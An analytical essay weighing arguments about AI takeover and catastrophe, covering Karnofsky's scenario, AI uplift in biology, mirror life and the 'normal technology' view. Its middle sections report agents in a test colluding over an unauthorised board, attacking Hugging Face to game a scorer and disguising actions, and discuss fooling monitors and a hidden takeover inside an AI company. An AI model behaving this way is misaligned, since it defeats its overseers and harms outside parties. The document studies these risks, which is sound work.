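In Karnofsky's scenario, running one copy of the AI for a year would cost about $32,000 at a rough 2021 price of one dollar for 10¹⁷ operations, which is less than many skilled researchers earn. Running 300 million copies would cost about $10 trillion, or a tenth of world output that year. The price of computing would have to fall a hundredfold for the total to fall to $100 billion. If the price halved every two and a half to four years, that would happen between 2038 and 2048.

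A reader of the essay on the EA Forum pointed out that a developer might spend its whole budget on training and have none left to run copies. Karnofsky replied that investors who had paid for a speculative project would probably pay as much again once it had worked. If they didn't, he said, more efficient computing would soon let someone else afford both the training and the copies. This seems right, because the technology would be so obviously valuable, but it means the first developer might not own all the copies.

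Existing populations of AI researchers are much smaller. The AI company Anthropic said that about 30,000 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. That is one ten-thousandth of Karnofsky's 300 million. The figure covers one platform at one company, so it doesn't show how many agents Anthropic could have run.

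These agents also fall short of the human-level AI in the scenario. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, but did not work fully autonomously in any area measured. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern", which works under human direction and can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

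An Anthropic experiment from April 2026 gives a rough idea of what AI agents cost. Nine Claude agents worked on an AI safety problem for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. That is $22.50 per agent-hour. At this price, 300 million agents would cost about $60 trillion a year, which nobody could pay. A million agents, still many more than the number of workers on the Manhattan Project at its peak, would cost about $200 billion a year, which a large state could perhaps afford.

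A million agents couldn't outnumber humanity, though. Hundreds of millions might win by making more of the weapons that already exist, but a much smaller population would have to rely more on an invention, a cyberattack or powerful allies. So the fewer copies anyone can afford to run, the more Karnofsky's conclusion depends on new technology.

### Finding work for them

Even if somebody could pay for the copies, it might be hard to use them all. One critic of the 2036 scenario doubts that an employer could absorb hundreds of millions of new workers in about a year. Someone would have to divide up the work and put it in order, which might be fairly easy for mining robots or surveillance drones but is much harder for knowledge work. A new design also earns nothing until somebody has tested, manufactured and sold it.

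The same critic concedes that research may be easier to divide than most office work, that some AIs could supervise others, and that organisations might have years to practise with weaker systems. Anthropic's 30,000 agents suggest this practice has already begun. Karnofsky assumed for simplicity that the whole population of AIs becomes available once one system is trained. A population that grew over several years would be easier to absorb.

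The critic also expects governments to take over much of the work, because states would see a rival's human-level AI as a grave threat. Governments might put the copies to work on weapons, surveillance and control of raw materials before slower scientific projects, and build isolated, well-defended sites to protect their AI from attack. A misaligned AI there would already have most of what Karnofsky's headquarters is meant to provide. The critic still finds an AI takeover plausible and doesn't think it would require hundreds of millions of copies.

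If it were hard to find jobs for the copies, running them would be less profitable. This is a weaker reason to doubt that they could take over, because AIs pursuing their own aims wouldn't need customers or an employer, though they would still need to organise themselves.

### Whether the copies would work together

Karnofsky assumes that the AIs would coordinate, and notes that they could email each other, but being able to communicate doesn't give them a reason to cooperate. When readers asked why AIs built for different purposes would want the same things, he replied that there was no clear answer. He thought it reasonably likely that they would share many goals, or find it easier to work with each other than with humans, if developers made them all in very similar ways. If they didn't, AIs on the human side might help to maintain a balance of power.

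The nine Claude agents in Anthropic's experiment were allowed to cooperate and shared their findings on a common forum. They closed 97 per cent of a performance gap, while two human researchers had closed 23 per cent of it in a week. The result is impressive, but the agents worked a combined 800 hours, about ten times what two people work in an ordinary week, so it doesn't show that the agents were better researchers or that the people would have failed with more time.

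In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test in which each agent was supposed to work alone. In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The report found that about 1,200 agents had contacted each other through an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

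Many of the agents had tasks that errors in the test had made impossible, and they were trying to trick the automated scorer into passing them, not to overthrow anyone. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. Although each agent had started with its own task, they cooperated closely. One organised hundreds of others, and some recruited volunteers for experiments that could ruin the volunteers' own chances of passing.

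The group reached several milestones that Wijk and colleagues think even a single long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached. This is good evidence that larger groups of agents can achieve more without any agent being smarter. But coordination sometimes broke down into conflict, and the investigators couldn't tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

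The group also wasted a lot of effort. The agents worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks within hours. They then spent days looking for ways around a check on how they had obtained those answers, which, as far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never put in place. A large population of similar AIs may be more united than a human organisation, but it may also be more likely to share a mistake.

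The incident gives some support to Karnofsky's idea that AIs could hide what they were doing with a company's computers. About 7 per cent of the records the investigators examined contained actions the agents had disguised, although the cases they found were all small tests. Mint reports that Anthropic defends against such behaviour with an automated monitor that checks every agent action before it happens and a second system that flags about 100,000 records a week for further review. Only about 50 of the most serious cases a week reach a person, so human oversight depends heavily on the automated checks being hard to fool.

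Cotra gives a more alarming personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She writes that the incident "feels like" more than halfway from the cheating people knew about six months earlier to a full AI takeover. This is an impression, and nobody has a way to measure it. She expects that within another six months, leading AI agents will be able to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company. They might then bring newer models into the group and gradually gain control of the company's research. A takeover could follow once governments and armies depended on those systems. The AIs would not need to invent a weapon in that case, because they would already be running the institutions that own existing weapons.

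## The view that wider access and a faster pace are dangerous without AI surpassing experts

Karnofsky's scenario depends on AIs turning against people. But people could also cause a catastrophe, deliberately or by accident, by using AI as a tool, and an AI that matched experts they could never have hired might be enough. AI could put destructive technologies within reach of many more people, do work that hardly any human would agree to do, and lead to dangerous inventions faster than governments could respond. None of this obviously requires an AI better than the best human scientists.

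### Destructive technologies in more hands

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks that we have avoided one by luck rather than by care, and that we cannot un-invent a technology once we have it.

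Bostrom illustrates the idea with "easy nukes". An atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, some metal and a battery. In this scenario, Szilard could not have kept the discovery secret for long. If the government had banned nuclear physics, the dismissed students would have speculated about the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the discovery anyway. After a few cities had been destroyed, governments might have tried to confiscate all batteries and glass.

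Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He means a world like ours, in which states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, nobody can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. A few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. His threshold for devastation is the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. This is far above Sotala's threshold of ten million deaths.

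The more people who can make a civilisation-destroying weapon, the more likely it is that someone will use one, even if nobody is cleverer than today's experts. Suppose one person in a million would use such a weapon if they could make it. If a thousand people can make it, the chance that at least one of them will use it is about 0.1 per cent. If a million people can, the chance is about 63 per cent, and with ten million it is close to certain. This calculation assumes that the people able to make the weapon are as likely to use it as anyone else. At present they may be less likely, since years of study and supervised work probably put off some dangerous people. In that case, letting people skip the training would increase the risk by more than calculated here.

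The weapon need not be very easy to make if one attack is enough to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom thinks most cities might survive if making a single small nuclear bomb took five semi-skilled people a year. If the same effort produced a biological agent that could kill billions from one release, he would expect civilisation to last only a few years. Some groups would try to make such weapons, as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

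AI could widen access by discovering an easier method or by teaching people an existing difficult one. Teaching helps only where ignorance is the obstacle. A terrorist with perfect instructions for a nuclear bomb would still need plutonium. Skill may be a larger part of the difficulty in biology, but people there need materials and equipment too, so governments can restrict those instead. Bostrom suggested leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers. The United States has since imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to an article in *Science* listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*.

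In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply to Bostrom on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson writes that people keep warning that technology such as guns, germs and hacking lets small groups do more and more damage, but that he has yet to see a data series showing such a trend. He also worries that very unlikely, extreme scenarios are a bad basis for policy, which has some force here because Bostrom's remedies include extremely intrusive surveillance. The lack of such data is a good reply to the claim that the world is already becoming more vulnerable. It is a weaker reply to the hypothesis itself, since a black ball could arrive without a run of smaller disasters first. Bostrom calls the truth of his hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

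A black ball could also be dangerous if only two or three states had it. During the Cold War, each superpower had missile submarines that would survive a surprise attack, so neither could gain much by striking first. Bostrom imagines a technology that makes the submarines easy to track. Each side might then attack for fear that the other was about to, even if neither had wanted a war. An AI that helped develop better sensors could create this danger without inventing a new kind of weapon.

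### Work that people refuse to do

Large projects have always needed many workers. This makes a project harder to carry out if most people would refuse to join it, and harder still if others would try to stop it. Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts argue that both refusal and opposition have hindered plans for genocide or for destroying humanity. If AI can do most of the work, such a plan needs very few willing people, so it becomes more likely that one will succeed.

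Workers are also a security risk to whoever employs them. Spies inside the Manhattan Project helped the Soviet Union build its own bomb, and Bostrom expects careless or disgruntled employees to leak any secret of that kind. Any recruit to a mass-murder plot might go to the police, so replacing recruits with software would leave fewer people who could expose it.

AI Impacts concedes that this argument identifies an effect but not its strength. Workers' scruples seem to be a fairly weak restraint on states. Bostrom recounts that many Manhattan Project scientists justified their work by the danger that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first, but carried on after Germany's defeat. Szilard wanted to demonstrate the bomb over an unpopulated area, but the government used it on cities. States can also pay workers, frighten them, or not tell them what they are building. A small group can't do much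 of this, so AI labour would probably make more difference to terrorists and cults, and perhaps to a ruler whose officials might disobey.

All this assumes that the AI will do what it is asked. Developers train their systems to refuse dangerous requests, so an AI could in principle refuse such work more often than a person would. The evidence so far is not very reassuring. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026), novices worked on biology problems on a computer, and 89.6 per cent of them reported little difficulty in getting information with both peaceful and harmful uses, despite the safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety-test report that the company published with the model in September, records that the model went along with misuse somewhat more readily than the earlier Claude Opus 5 and was more likely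 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't check.

A plotter must win over human recruits one at a time, but a trick that works on one copy of an AI will probably work on the others. Developers can add separate software that blocks dangerous exchanges, as Anthropic does. This helps less when people can download a model and run it themselves, because they can leave out the blocking software.

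### A century of inventions in ten years

Even if access did not widen, dangerous inventions might come too quickly. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), ask what would have happened if all the discoveries and technologies of 1925 to 2025 had arrived within ten years.

The first nonstop flight across the Pacific would have taken place in late 1925, and people would have walked on the Moon in mid-1929. Physicists would have discovered nuclear fission in mid-1926 and tested an atomic bomb early the next year. The Second World War would have lasted about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis, in late 1928, would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. The real crisis lasted thirteen days. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, later wrote that if the president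 and his advisers had had to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a different and much riskier course.

If thinking and talking had sped up as well, the same events would have happened faster. But MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people are hard to speed up and that many institutions run on fixed schedules. They therefore offer a second version, in which technology develops at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. Such people would plausibly have handled nuclear weapons worse than we did.

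They think something like this is likely. Once AI can do almost all the thinking that research requires, they expect as much progress in under a decade as a century would bring at the recent rate, mainly because they estimate that AI research effort would keep growing far faster than human research effort. They take into account that experiments can be slow, and expect more progress in mathematics and computational biology than in drug development.

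The destructive technologies they list are bioweapons, drone swarms, nanotechnology and others that nobody has concretely anticipated. They also worry about autocracies that rely on AI, a takeover by whoever controls the most advanced systems, and races to claim resources in space. These dangers are as much political as technical, and people would have little time to debate them before somebody took a step that was hard to reverse.

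MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to become far more capable than people. But their argument about pace depends only on a quantitative gap, since human researchers would make roughly the same progress by 2125 without AI. The resulting inventions could still differ from ours as much as ours differ from those of 1925.

MacAskill and Moorhouse claim that rapid progress would cause particular problems, because people learn to manage new technologies partly by trial and error over decades. They don't claim that it would be worse overall than progress at the usual pace. A faster pace also wouldn't increase the number of catastrophic technologies that could be invented.

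Bostrom describes a case from the history of nuclear testing where extra time might have mattered. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 proved them right. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the ingredients would contribute nothing. Fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in the Castle Bravo calculation and not the one about the atmosphere.

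He then supposes that the scientists had found a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere and needed ten more years to settle the matter. He thinks they might have gone ahead anyway, for fear that Germany would. Faster research would present rival states with such choices more often. It would also speed up some of the checking, since people could resolve Teller's worry by calculation. The danger is greater where a check requires a long physical test, or an agreement between governments that don't trust each other.

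### Mirror life

Mirror bacteria are an example of a danger that faster research could bring closer. Many of the molecules in living things come in left- and right-handed forms, like gloves, and all known life uses the same handedness for its proteins and the same one for its DNA. Mirror bacteria would be made of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had been working towards making such an organism, warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and might spread widely because few natural enemies could attack them. Nobody can make mirror bacteria yet. The group thought that doing so would take at least a decade and a lot of money, and recommended that nobody try unless new evidence showed it to be safe.

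People foresaw the danger of mirror life without the help of a superhuman mind, and they expect that people could eventually build the organism too. So AI could bring mirror life closer even if its advantage over people were only quantitative, such as greater speed. If all the necessary work went ten times faster, a decade of work would take a year. Laboratory work would surely not speed up that much, but even a threefold speedup would cut the decade to little more than three years.

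Ten years is perhaps long enough for scientists to hold conferences, funders to withdraw their money, suppliers to start checking orders, and governments to negotiate a treaty, but one to three years is not long for most of these steps. The same organism would therefore be more dangerous if it arrived earlier.

Restraint currently depends on the scarcity of skills as well as on time. Few researchers have the skills to make mirror life, so an agreement among them not to make it does much to prevent it. An AI with the same skills, working for someone who hadn't agreed, would weaken that restraint even if it worked no faster than the researchers. However, the scientists' warning came from careful reasoning, and AI might help produce the next one sooner, which would be valuable if governments and laboratories acted on it in time.

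### Where developers draw the line

AI companies have turned some of these worries into thresholds that they check before releasing a model. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. According to a copy of the definitions in *CB Threat Models*, a model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use previously made weapons capable of catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. In its September system card, Anthropic describes CB-2 as "functionally replacing rare expert talent", and it considers the need for such talent the main obstacle to developing a new weapon.

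OpenAI's Preparedness Framework makes a similar distinction. In the April 2025 version, a model counts as High in biology and chemistry if it gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known threats. It counts as Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could complete the whole process without human help, given suitable equipment.

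CB-1 and High are mostly about ordinary people getting access to restricted technologies. CB-2 and Critical come closer to being about novel technology. But even a model that reached CB-2 would only have to be able to replace the rare experts, not surpass them. The companies evidently think serious danger begins well before AI is qualitatively smarter than people.

Anthropic has reworded its higher threshold, CB-2. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* explains that CB-2 used to cover helping moderately resourced teams with expert support. To meet it under version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy, a model must be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, not a substantive change. The new version sounds harder to meet, since a model could save a competent team years of work without being able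 to replace the best person in the field.

Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 put the model at CB-1 and below CB-2. The company called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic had therefore judged that the model could greatly help the people most able to build a weapon without crossing the threshold for novel weapons. In September, it reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty".

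Anthropic reserves Mythos for vetted users and gives the public the same model under the name Fable, with safeguards that block dangerous work in biology. In July it also treated Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, and its Transparency Hub reports the same for the newer Sonnet 5.5. So Anthropic's protection against misuse by novices now depends largely on the safeguards and no longer on the models lacking dangerous knowledge.

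These verdicts are hard for outsiders to check. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 and raised concerns about the assessment's dependence on labour-intensive tests. As far as the reviewers knew, the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May 2026. A company that releases models every few weeks may struggle to repeat slow expert studies for each one.

### Novices in the laboratory

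An AI that answers biology questions well may still be little help to a beginner in the laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI helped 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus, using a harmless stand-in. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

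Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). This gap is far too small to show that AI made a difference. AI did seem to help with some parts. In growing cells, for example, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Participants with AI also got further on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

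Hong and colleagues pooled the results in an analysis they had not planned beforehand and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI making success less likely, having no effect, or having a fairly large benefit. The trial could not distinguish well between these possibilities because so few people finished. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it.

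The result was still a surprise. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict it in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Hong and colleagues report that the forecast was for 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group to succeed. One reason for expecting more was that AI had done well on written tests. A co-author of the trial notes in a post for METR (2026) that OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

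The gap has several possible explanations. Laboratory work involves skills that are hard to put into words, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. The models also frequently suggested incorrect materials for one of the harder tasks, and an analysis of the participants' conversations by the research organisations SecureBio and RAND, summarised by Homeland Security Newswire, found that bad advice was common. Newer models might improve their advice more easily than they could teach manual skill. The participants may also not have known how to use the models well, although those who used them more were no more successful at growing cells.

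AI helped novices far more in the study by Zhang and colleagues, where all the work was on a computer. Novices with access to LLMs were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four problem sets where a comparison was possible. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. If so, AI may for now help people more with planning an attack than with carrying one out.

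Anthropic's view that its models have reached CB-1 can be consistent with the trial. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, which are older than any in Anthropic's 2026 system cards, and many of their participants had less training than the people CB-1 describes. A company may also prefer to assume a danger it can't rule out. But the trial shows that good test scores are weak evidence that a model helps people in a laboratory, and most of the evidence about newer models comes from tests that don't involve laboratory work.

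A newer study, described in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), has the same limitation. The AI company compared how much its own model, Beam, and an existing model, Kimi K3, helped novices write a plan for making a dangerous virus, but nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Reflection concluded that neither model offered material uplift, citing the small number of participants and one extreme result. Those seem better reasons for calling the study inconclusive. The company has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

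All three studies gave AI to novices, but the greater risk may come from people with a few years of training, who can recognise a bad answer, ask a better question and do the practical work. Such people far outnumber world-leading specialists, and AI could plausibly bring them closer to that level before it turns a beginner into a competent biologist.

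## The view that institutions, production and practical experience would slow any AI

The arguments so far mostly rest on the assumption that a large supply of good thinking soon becomes usable technology. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt this. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they predict that AI will transform the economy and society, as electricity did, but over decades. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan explains that by "normal" he means that many bottlenecks stand between what AI can do and its effects on the world, good or bad, not that AI is mundane.

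If this view is right, being faster or qualitatively smarter than people would not quickly give an AI a decisive advantage, because it would still have to wait for laboratories, permits, factories and experienced staff.

### Four stages

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four things that people often group together as AI progress. *Invention* is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. *Innovation* is the development of products and applications that use those methods. *Adoption* is a person's or firm's decision to use one, and *diffusion* is the wider social process through which use spreads. They expect limits on the speed of every stage.

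Invention has been fast, but they suspect that AI researchers crowd around popular ideas, as happened when the field neglected neural networks for decades. They point to an analysis of over a billion citations, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. They also expect AI to take over AI research gradually, rather than to start improving itself without limit at some particular moment. But they think their argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast.

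On innovation, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AlphaZero, a game-playing program, with self-driving cars. AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data. This took over two decades, and safety limited how much larger each round could be than the last. Narayanan and Kapoor add that organisations never write down much of what they know, so developers may have to learn it separately in each one. New scientific and social knowledge may also require experiments on people, which societies are unlikely to let anyone scale up quickly.

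Counting users can make adoption look faster than it is. About 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Even electricity spread slowly. Its benefits hardly showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factories gained little until their owners redesigned them around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

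These stages describe the spread of AI itself, and anything AI invented would still need its own development and production. But a catastrophe doesn't need wide adoption. A new weapon might need only one laboratory and one factory, whereas electricity raised national productivity only after thousands of factories had changed. Slow adoption by ordinary firms is therefore weak evidence about how soon a catastrophe could happen, and the argument that it would be delayed has to rest mainly on the time needed for testing and production.

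### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the picture of mice, chimpanzees, people and future AI as points on one scale of intelligence. They argue that intelligence is not well defined across species, and that what matters is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Like Grace, they think modern humans are more powerful than their distant ancestors because of better knowledge and tools, not biology.

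They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But they think people can use audits, monitoring, restricted access and automatic shut-offs to stop a capable AI from acquiring power. People who worry about superintelligence tend to think these controls will fail, and so concentrate on giving the AI good aims.

They argue that "superintelligence" does not mark a coherent threshold, because there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help. They concede that chess is an exception, since a human partner can hardly do better than to use the machine's moves, but they expect few real tasks to be like that. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections and similar events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion is narrow. They point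 out that people often give to charity voluntarily, so an AI that raised far more money than human fundraisers wouldn't clearly refute it.

This argument doesn't rule out a qualitative gap between an AI and people who lack it. It implies that people who keep control of their AI could match what the AI could do alone. That offers little protection if those people are planning the catastrophe, or if waiting for human decisions makes them too slow to keep up.

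The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). The reply cites a half-joking 2017 paper that uses the same kind of argument to purportedly prove that no machine could be larger than a human, since "larger" might refer to height, weight or volume. That conclusion is false, because a jumbo jet is larger than a person. The group also sees no reason why skill should stop at the human level. In forecasting, "superforecasters" outperformed pundits, and teams with better software then outperformed the superforecasters.

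The reply is convincing about the concept of superintelligence, because a vague boundary can still have clear cases on either side. It is less convincing against the distinction between capability and power, since a mind could be superintelligent by anyone's standard and still have to wait two years for a factory.

### Whether more thinking speeds up science

*A critique of AI takeover scenarios* (2022), an earlier Effective Altruism Forum essay by a writer who posts as Fods12, applies similar doubts to weapons. It responds to Karnofsky, Cotra and Yudkowsky and names three neglected obstacles: extra thinking may not speed up science much, new weapons are hard to develop and build, and an AI may struggle to manipulate large groups of people.

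Fods12 notes that the number of academic articles published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years. Funding and the number of researchers have also grown a great deal, but scientific progress has not obviously accelerated. Larger civilisations have not consistently advanced faster than smaller ones either. Fods12 suspects that social and political institutions and the quality of the data that instruments can collect matter more. Conceptual breakthroughs may also have to wait until earlier work makes them possible, which would explain why several researchers often make the same discovery independently at about the same time.

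Simultaneous discoveries are good evidence that adding researchers at a given moment produces some duplicated work. They are weaker evidence against the value of speed, because discoveries build largely on earlier ones, which faster researchers could also make sooner. One reader replied to Fods12 that a society of AIs would think and communicate much faster than ours, so its ideas would accumulate faster too. Another thought Fods12 was imagining AI that only does the jobs we call science, when it could also help to gather evidence and build tools.

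The growth in publications could mean that extra research effort makes little difference. It could also mean that discoveries keep getting harder and only the extra effort has kept progress going, in which case suddenly adding many AIs doing research would still produce a burst of results. Even then, if a fixed share of the work consisted of experiments that could not be sped up, that share would limit the overall speed-up.

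### Building new weapons

Fods12 makes a stronger case about weapons. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten years to build and fit out. New weapons require precision factories, special materials, repeated tests and know-how that people acquire only by doing the work. Fods12 therefore expects that even a very advanced AI would need years to build a nanofactory, a plant for molecular manufacturing, and that secrecy would make the task harder.

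The reader who had defended the value of speed replied that intelligence can partly replace experiments, so an AI much cleverer than any human might need far fewer of them. This would have to be true of only one of many powerful technologies. The reader expected the step from human-level AI to swarms of tiny robots to take between a day and five years, and guessed that Fods12 might say three to ten years. If that guess is right, the two ranges overlap, and the disagreement is mainly about whether the fastest cases are possible.

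Peacetime programmes such as the F-35 are a poor guide to how quickly someone could build a weapon in an emergency. The Manhattan Project is a better one, because the US government treated it as urgent and paid for almost everything it needed. *Atomic Audit* (1998), a Brookings Institution study that Stephen Schwartz edited, breaks down its cost of about $1.89 billion up to the end of 1945:

| Item | Cost (millions of dollars) | Share (rounded) |
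|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, mostly plants for enriching uranium | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford, reactors and plants for making plutonium | 390 | 21% |
| Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Special materials, heavy water plants and overheads | 167 | 9% |

Los Alamos and the other research accounted for less than 8 per cent of the Manhattan Project's cost. If an AI had done all of that work for free, the government would still have had to spend over $1.7 billion. Most of the workforce was also employed in construction and plant operation. Vincent Jones's official army history, *Manhattan* (1985), gives a total of about 129,000 people in June 1944, of whom some 84,500 were construction workers and 40,500 operated the plants.

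German chemists discovered fission in December 1938. Major construction at Oak Ridge began about four years later, in February 1943, and the first atomic bomb test took place about two and a half years after that, in July 1945. Scientists spent the first four years on theory, small experiments and persuading governments to act. An AI that already had the answers might have removed much of this delay, although officials who were slow to act on physicists' advice might also have been slow to trust its advice.

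The later period depended heavily on materials. Los Alamos finished designing the uranium bomb by February 1945 but didn't have enough enriched uranium for it until July. Some of the design work also depended on production. In 1944, measurements of the first plutonium from a reactor showed that it wouldn't work in the simpler type of bomb, so Los Alamos had to reorganise around a more difficult design. One of the project's chemists had warned that this might happen, but nobody could measure the plutonium until a reactor had produced some.

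Better ideas might still have made the plants cheaper. The US government paid for several methods of enriching uranium at once because nobody knew which would work. It gave up on the gas centrifuge, which later became the standard method and uses a small fraction of the electricity that the wartime plants needed. An AI that knew this in 1942 might have saved a lot of money, if workshops then could have made good enough centrifuges.

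The Manhattan Project therefore counts against stories in which an AI invents a superweapon and has it ready within weeks, but it doesn't support a delay of decades. A government that badly wanted the weapon built a new industry in under three years with 1940s machinery. Nuclear weapons also depend unusually heavily on scarce materials, so a technology that didn't need such materials could go from design to use much faster.

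### The most eager users

The US government built new, single-purpose factories for nuclear technology rather than waiting for existing ones to adapt, as the country had done with electricity. The AI Futures Project makes a related argument about AI. It says Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, such as hospitals and courts, when the boldest users will determine the pace of change. In its scenario, the users who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces.

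It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals deciding to adopt it, and $800 million of contracts that the US Defense Department signed with four AI companies in the summer of 2025. The figure for doctors is less impressive than it sounds, since asking a chatbot to check a treatment plan differs from letting it choose one. But the group is right that hours of use can be a misleading measure, because an official could get a bad policy from an AI in a single session.

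A more serious problem with using Narayanan and Kapoor's argument here is that their essay explicitly excludes military AI, on the grounds that it involves classified capabilities and needs a deeper analysis. That is reasonable for an essay about the economy, but it means they say little about the armed forces, the organisations most likely to turn AI research into new weapons.

The AI Futures Project also doubts that the outside world limits how fast an AI can learn. It argues that because teenagers learn to drive in a few months, the two decades that self-driving cars needed must reflect how inefficiently AI learned from its data. This is partly right, but a teenager already has years of experience of how objects and people move, and a regulator may want far more evidence about a fleet of cars than about one new driver. More efficient learning would also not shorten the time it takes to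 build a plant.

The group accepts that AI faces more barriers where it needs robots or rebuilt factories, but doesn't consider them insurmountable, especially if AI helps with the intellectual and bureaucratic work. This help could be very useful where paperwork causes the delay, but even if AI got a permit in a day, construction would still take time.

### What 2026 has added

The journalist Derek Thompson, who is otherwise worried about AI, accepted in 2026 that its effects on jobs so far looked normal. Even radiologists, whose work had seemed easy to automate, were seeing rising employment and wages. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the economy, but it is weak evidence against the AI Futures Project, whose scenario depends on what happens inside AI companies, where adoption has been fast. Anthropic, for example, has tens of thousands of research agents.

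Kapoor and Narayanan have continued to examine such claims closely in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter they named after their essay. In May 2026, they and three colleagues questioned Google's announcement that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. The prompt was many thousands of lines long, and Google had not released the prompt, the code or the logs. Even so, they thought the experiment added to the evidence that agents can make progress on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. A later essay, which Kapoor and Narayanan date to August in *At a glance*, concludes that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research, based on two case studies that it describes as early evidence.

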